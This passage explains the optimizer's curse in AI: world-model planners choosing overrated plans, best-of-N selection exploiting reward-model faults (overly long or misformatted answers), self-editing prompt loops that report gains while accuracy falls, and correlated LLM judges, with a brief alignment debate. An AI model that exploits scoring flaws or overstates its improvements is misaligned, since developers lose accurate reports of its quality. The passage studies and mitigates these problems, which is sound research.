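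In a more extreme version, Jia and colleagues retrieved, for each Metaworld task, the 30 recorded demonstrations that started and ended most like it. The robot solved at most 87 of 168 new tasks when the world model chose among these demonstrations, but 127 when the researchers ignored the model and averaged them. On PushT, where the model was accurate, averaging solved only 44 of 96 tasks, while starting a search from demonstrations solved about 80.

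Averaging's success on Metaworld depended on knowing the final position of the robot's hand, which planners often don't know. The researchers used this position to find relevant demonstrations, and without it averaging solved only 13 tasks. Much of averaging's advantage came from putting the hand in the right place, which the definition of success required, and less came from moving the object.

A planner that stays close to its data can't do much better than the people or programs that produced the data. Qu and colleagues see this as a dilemma for driving systems, because improving requires moving away from the data, where the predictions are least reliable.

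### Collecting data where the planner goes

A developer can also let the planner carry out its plans, record what happens and retrain the model on the results. If the model overrated a plan, the new data will show it. The next search may then find a different overrated plan, so the process usually takes several rounds.

Kim and colleagues compared ways of choosing 300 new videos for the model whose training data had only 0.5% unusual actions.

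| Source of the new videos | Regret after retraining |
|---|---|
| No new videos | 0.73 |
| More of the same behavior | 0.38 |
| Actions about which the model is most uncertain | 0.38 |
| Actions the model ranks highest | 0.34 |
| Actions chosen evenly | 0.31 |
| Actions most lacking in the data | 0.29 |

Trying the actions that the model ranked highest worked better than recording more of the same behavior, but filling gaps in the data worked better still. This is probably because a model can also underrate good actions, and following its rankings never corrects those errors. Choosing actions by the model's uncertainty did no better than recording more of the same behavior, which suggests that its uncertainty estimates were a poor guide to where it was wrong.

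New data about bad plans can be hard to get, because somebody has to carry the plans out. Qu and colleagues stage failures in a simulator. Poorly trained drivers and deliberate disturbances cause accidents, and an expert driving program labels each situation with what the car should have done. Their planner then drives in the simulator for up to a million steps while they keep retraining the world model. It completed 95% of its test routes on average, more than any system they compared it with. That result reflects the whole system, including a penalty for predicted collisions, so it doesn't show how much the new data reduced the curse. It also doesn't show that the simulator's accidents resemble real ones.

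### Algorithms that seek out uncertain options

Some learning algorithms are optimistic rather than pessimistic. *R-Max* assumes that any action it has tried fewer than a set number of times will earn the maximum possible reward, so it keeps heading for those actions. Once it has tried an action that many times, it uses the rewards it has observed instead.

This looks like a deliberate way to cause the optimizer's curse. It works when choices repeat because the program tries the actions it overrates and then corrects its estimates. If it underrates an action, it avoids that action and may never learn that it was good.

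Suppose a program can play any of ten machines. It has the payoff for one machine, which is 6 per play, but not the payoffs for the other nine. One of those nine pays 8 per play and the other eight pay nothing. The program tries each of the nine 20 times, which takes 180 plays, and then uses the best machine.

| Total plays | Earnings from the known machine | Earnings after trying the others |
|---|---|---|
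| 200 | 1,200 | 320 |
| 10,000 | 60,000 | 78,720 |

With 10,000 plays, the losses from failed trials are small compared with the gain from finding a better machine. With 200 plays, too little time is left to benefit from the discovery. An executive who will fund only one project is in an even worse position, because she can't use what she learns from it.

Trials also have to be reversible. A program that loses a video game can start again, but a car that tries an unfamiliar maneuver in traffic may crash. As Qu and colleagues point out, exploring beyond competent driving means experiencing failures, which nobody can do on public roads. Optimism can therefore make sense in a simulator and pessimism on the road, even with the same world model.

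### Declining to search so widely

Another response is to limit the search. For example, the trader whose extra forecasts misled her could have asked for fewer if she had known how unreliable some of them were.

A planner can also average several of its best plans instead of relying on the single highest-scoring one. Qu and colleagues' planner carries out a weighted average of its 16 best candidates. In Yin and colleagues' tests on PushT, 35.4% of movements left the range of the training data with a planner that carried out a single sampled plan, compared with 0.7% with a planner that averaged its best samples. The two planners also differed in other ways, so averaging may not explain the whole difference.

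In debates about AI alignment, some people argue that Goodhart's curse is less threatening than it sounds, because it is a problem with a particular procedure and an intelligent agent can decide not to use that procedure. They reject the strong reading, on which a very capable agent will do terrible things to anyone whose values it understands imperfectly. For example, a man understands imperfectly what his sister wants, but few people would expect him to ruin her life if he became much more intelligent. If he imagined rating a trillion plans for her future and carrying out the top one, he could foresee that the winner would probably only look good. On this view, he would therefore help her some other way, such as by considering a few sensible plans and asking her about them.

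Critics reply that his ability to notice a bad plan is imperfect. If he misunderstands what his sister wants, the same misunderstanding may keep him from seeing that anything is wrong. They also doubt that people can predict by introspection what they would do with far greater abilities, since most people were wrong as children about what they would be like as adults. A third objection is that people learned how to care for one another over many generations, partly because the people being cared for could object and resist. Many rulers have harmed people while trying to help them, and a new kind of AI system wouldn't automatically have learned from that history.

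The argument does show that the curse isn't an inevitable result of intelligence. An agent that knows its estimates are unreliable can choose a procedure that depends on them less. But to decide how far to search, it needs some idea of how large its errors are and where they occur, which is the same information that shrinkage and pessimism require. Limiting the search also worsens results when the model is good. On PushT, a planner limited to the smaller search would have solved 62 tasks instead of 70.

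## Picking the best of many language model outputs

A language model usually answers the same question differently each time, so one way to get a better answer is to ask many times. In *best-of-N*, the model writes N outputs, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The reward model was trained on pairs of outputs in which the better one was identified by a person or by a check against a known answer.

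Each output is an option, and its score is an estimate of its quality. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance of the scores is then 1.25, of which 80% comes from differences in quality. If scores are centered on zero, 80% of the highest score is quality and 20% is error, on average.

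| Number of outputs (N) | Winner's score | Quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |

As with the company's projects, the quality of the chosen output and the error in its score both grow with N. If real reward models behaved like this, cost would be the user's only reason to stop asking for more outputs.

### Why quality peaks and falls

Real reward models behave differently. Measuring this takes reliable quality ratings for thousands of outputs, which are expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then selected outputs with the smaller models.

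As N increased, the winner's score from the smaller model kept rising, while its true quality rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to the true quality:

quality = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N).

The square of d measures how far selection shifts the outputs from what the language model normally writes. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, quality peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 outputs and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. The researchers chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 outputs, and it then predicted the results of a search of 60,000.

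The optimizer's curse explains the first term, αd. For N between 16 and 1,000, the highest of N normal draws averages about 1.3d standard deviations above the mean. With independent normal errors, score and quality should therefore both rise in nearly straight lines as d increases, but quality should rise more slowly, at 80% of the score's rate in the example above. The rest of the score's rise comes from selecting outputs with favorable errors.

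The second term, −βd², bends the quality curve downward, which independent normal errors can't do. Heavy-tailed errors could make quality sink back toward the average, but Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to systematic faults that appear when outputs are unlike the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. Best-of-N will then select answers that are far too long. The researchers inferred this cause from the shape of the curve and didn't measure the two kinds of error separately.

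Gao and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to produce high-scoring outputs. They calculated that retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during this training should reduce the downward bend but leave the loss from random error unchanged. Their experiment left out another source of error, since people's real preferences may differ from the large reward model's scores.

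Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale to find out how much additional training data would help. They used a 70-billion-parameter model to measure true quality and trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they recorded the highest true quality that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 outputs.

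They also proved an upper limit for a simplified case in which the quality of outputs is independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. Each comparison involves two outputs, so M comparisons provide information about at most 2M of them. Even a perfect user of the data can do no better than pick the best of those 2M, so by the same argument that limits the highest of N errors, the average gain is at most

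σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the fraction of outputs that are relevant to a given question. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%.

The measured peaks followed the predicted shape closely, even when about a third of the labels were wrong. For the smallest reward model, a curve proportional to ln M fitted almost as well as one proportional to the square root of ln M, so the experiment shows that the benefit of more data grows very slowly but doesn't establish the exact formula. The limit explains why quality stops rising but not why it falls. The fall again points to faults in the reward model.

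### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

If unfamiliar outputs cause the decline, a penalty for unfamiliarity should reduce it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, adapted the pessimism used in planning to best-of-N. Their method, *caution*, works as follows:

1. A reward model processes an output in layers, each of which turns the text into a list of numbers. The researchers take the list from the tenth layer.
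2. They train a second network, the predictor, to produce the same list from the same text. Its training examples are ordinary outputs that the language model wrote in response to practice questions.
3. The predictor is accurate for text that resembles those examples and less accurate for other text. Its squared error therefore measures how unfamiliar an output is.
4. They choose the output with the highest adjusted score, which is the reward model's score minus k times the squared error.

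This requires no human judgments or correct answers beyond those already used to train the reward model. The name is the opposite of *curiosity*, a method that rewards a learning program for reaching situations it can't predict. A predictor with the same architecture as the reward model had about half the prediction error of a simpler one but led to slightly worse choices, apparently because it also predicted unfamiliar outputs well.

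Yu and colleagues prove that caution helps in a simplified model. Each output has many normally distributed features, and its quality is a weighted sum of some of them. The reward model weights those features correctly but also gives weight to irrelevant ones. If the irrelevant features add r times as much spread to the scores as quality does, plain best-of-N picks an output whose average quality is 1/√(1 + r²) times that of the best output. When r is 1, that is about 71%, however large N is.

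With caution, the average shortfall stays below a fixed amount:

1. The penalty is large enough that an output's adjusted score is never much above its true quality.
2. The truly best output also receives a penalty, but on average no more than an ordinary output does, because irrelevant features don't affect which output is best.
3. The chosen output's adjusted score is at least as high as the best output's, so its quality can be lower by little more than that penalty.

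Since the best output's quality keeps growing with N, the fraction lost approaches zero. In this model, plain best-of-N also keeps improving as N grows, but more slowly, so the theorem addresses the optimizer's curse and not the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. The theorem also assumes that the predictor's training examples contain none of the irrelevant features, whereas in the experiments those examples were ordinary outputs of the same language model.

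The experiments used a language model with 3 billion parameters and an older reward model. The researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but also tested it on harder mathematics and on varied reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of chosen answers that were correct.

| Task | Plain, at its best N | Plain, N = 512 | Caution, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
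|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

With 512 outputs, caution beat plain best-of-N on all three tasks, by 9.6 percentage points on GSM8K. The 15.5% improvement that the paper emphasizes is the relative difference between caution's highest accuracy at any N and plain best-of-N's accuracy at 512. On the two harder tasks, a user who knew the best N for plain best-of-N would have got higher accuracy from it than from caution at 512.

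The last column gives the results of ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the most familiar output. On the harder tasks, this worked better than the other methods, so using the scores there did more harm than good. A developer has to choose how much weight to give the penalty based on how reliable the reward model is for the task.

Yu and colleagues found that high-scoring wrong answers were often long and did not state the final result in the required format. In one case, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Part of the gain may therefore come from removing badly formatted answers, which a much simpler program could also do.

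### Systems that edit themselves

Best-of-N makes one choice, but some systems make such choices repeatedly to improve themselves. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposes four new versions of its instruction and answers the same n test questions with each. The best version replaces the current instruction if it scores higher.

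Suppose that the true effects of the proposed changes have a standard deviation of s, and each measured effect has its own normal error of size e. On a fresh test, the average amount by which the best-looking change is overestimated is

overstated gain = M × e² / √(s² + e²),

where M is the average of the highest of K standard normal draws and K is the number of proposals. For four proposals, M is 1.03. If s is 6 percentage points and e is 8, the gain is overstated by 6.6 points. Using 16 times as many questions would reduce e to 2 points and the overstatement to about 0.65.

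The proposals also share an error, because the system compares them all with the same current version. If that version scored too low on the test by chance, every proposal looks better than it is. This error averages zero on a fresh test, so it doesn't appear in the formula.

The formula covers the best-looking change whether or not the system adopts it. Adopting only changes that appear to help is a second kind of selection, and it matters even when there is just one proposal. Suppose a change lowers accuracy by e, and the system measures its effect with a normal error of size e:

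1. The change appears helpful only if the error is greater than e, or more than one standard deviation. This happens about one time in six.
2. When a normal error exceeds one standard deviation, it averages 1.53 standard deviations.
3. An accepted change therefore has a measured gain of 0.53e on average, while its true effect is a loss of e. The system overstates the gain by 1.53e.

If e is 4 points, the system records an average gain of about 2 points when it accepts a change that actually lowers its accuracy by 4. With four such proposals per round and independent errors, it would accept one in about half of the rounds. Its accuracy could therefore keep falling while it recorded steady gains.

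Hu and Tang measured how often proposed rewrites were harmful by scoring each one on 600 questions not used in the selection. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites did, depending on the model and task.

### How a lucky version can block better ones

Most of these systems reuse the same test questions in every round. Suppose the current version would answer 60% of all possible questions correctly but happens to get 70% of the test questions right. A new version that would answer 65% of all possible questions correctly, and gets 65% of the test questions right, is better but loses the comparison. The system will keep the current version until it finds one that scores above 70% on the test. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in*. The inflated score also keeps out some harmful changes. It is less of an obstacle to new versions that get lucky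 on the same test questions, as versions with similar instructions often do.

Their data are consistent with this account but don't prove it. With 16 test questions, the first changes that systems accepted in the opening round were overstated by 9.1 points on average, close to the model's prediction of 9.0, though the prediction was off by several points on individual tasks. Changes accepted later, against a version already chosen on the same questions, were overstated by only 5.2 points, compared with a prediction of 9.7 for fresh questions. A smaller overstatement is expected if a lucky current version makes it harder for new errors to get through. But in a small trial on one task, drawing new questions in every round did not improve the final result.

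### Stricter rules for accepting changes

An obvious remedy is to demand more evidence before accepting a change. Hu and Tang compared the usual *greedy* rule, which accepts any measured improvement, with several alternatives:

- A *McNemar test* looks at the questions on which the two versions differ and accepts the new one only if it wins significantly more of them.
- *Select-then-confirm* chooses the best proposal on half of the questions and accepts it only if it also beats the current version on the other half, as in sample splitting.
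- A *Bayes gate* shrinks the measured effects toward the average effect of earlier proposals and accepts the best one only if its posterior mean is positive. In the example above, if the average proposal lowers accuracy by 4.5 points and errors are independent, the measured gain has to exceed 8 points.

They wrote down their hypotheses before running the main study, which had eight runs for each rule and setting. The table shows the greedy rule's results, in percentage points, with 16 and with 256 test questions. The excess is the final score on the test questions minus accuracy on the 600 unseen questions.

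| Task and model size | Real gain, 16 | Real gain, 256 | Excess, 16 | Excess, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions, 1.5 billion | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| Classifying questions, 7 billion | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Sorting bank customers' messages, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| School mathematics, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

A longer test made the scores much less inflated in every task, but it clearly improved the results only in question classification. None of the stricter rules reliably beat the greedy one. With 16 questions, the Bayes gate scored 2.1 points lower than the greedy rule on average and select-then-confirm scored 1.6 points lower, though both differences could be due to chance. The Bayes gate did worst in mathematics, where its prior came from a single earlier run.

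A strict test such as the McNemar test can reject too many useful changes. In the 16 runs on classifying questions, the greedy rule accepted 41 changes, 7 of them harmful. The McNemar test accepted only 3, none of them harmful, but the systems missed most of the available improvement and finished 7 to 12 points behind.

The overstatement also appeared in GEPA, a widely available program that improves instructions by having a language model reflect on its failures. With 16 test questions, GEPA's own scores showed a gain of 38.8 points in classifying questions, but the real gain was 19.2. In classifying bank messages, they showed a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. A longer test made the scores more accurate but didn't lead GEPA to better instructions, because it left less of the budget for search. Within the same budget, GEPA could build up a pool of 91 candidates with 16 questions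 but only 9 with 256.

The risk of overestimating an improvement is greatest once the easy improvements are gone. When Hu and Tang started a newer model from an instruction that was already good, the first four runs with 16 questions showed average gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on the two classification tasks, but the real changes were −2.2 points and zero.

### What fresh tests can remove

The loop can keep its noisy method of choosing, as long as somebody measures the result separately. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 questions never used for selection. In loops with 16 test questions, the system's estimate of its gain was 10.8 points too high on average, and the fresh test removed this bias. The fresh test took 128 extra answers, about a tenth as many as the loop had already used.

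A single fresh measurement was still off by about 5.7 points, while the average real gain was 6.2. Doubling the fresh test to 128 questions only reduced the typical error to 4.4 points. A test of this size can show whether a method works on average over many runs, but it can't reliably show whether one run succeeded. It also becomes biased if someone uses it to choose among several runs.

These experiments scored answers against known correct ones. When a reward model does the scoring, testing on fresh questions removes less of the overestimate. If the reward model overrates long answers, it will overrate them on new questions too, so a system that has learned to write long answers will still score too high. Scoring the same output twice doesn't help either, because a reward model normally gives it the same score both times.

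### Why judges who agree can all be wrong

Developers can instead average the scores of several judges, often language models themselves. Arbuzov gives the variance of the average error of k judges, each with error variance σ² and with a correlation of ρ between any two judges' errors:

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

The second term shrinks as the developer adds judges, but the first doesn't. The k judges are equivalent to only k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones.

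| Correlation of errors | 3 judges are worth | 12 judges are worth | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 12 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Averaging the scores of twelve judges cuts their independent random noise to 29% of one judge's, but it doesn't remove the bias they share. As with the leaderboard of AI models, the average is so stable that it looks more trustworthy than it is.

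A language model that compares two answers may favor whichever comes first. Asking it again with the order reversed cancels this bias, but not a bias toward long answers, because an answer's length doesn't depend on its position.

Using judges from different model families makes their errors less correlated, though some correlation remains. Arbuzov cites evidence that such panels agree with human raters better than one strong judge does. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which combining several reward models reduced the exploitation of scoring errors but didn't eliminate it. If the people who compared outputs tended to prefer confident answers, every reward model trained on their choices may overrate confidence. Agreement among judges can't reveal a fault they share, so developers need evidence that doesn't depend on the judges, such as a known correct answer or the result of acting on the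 output.
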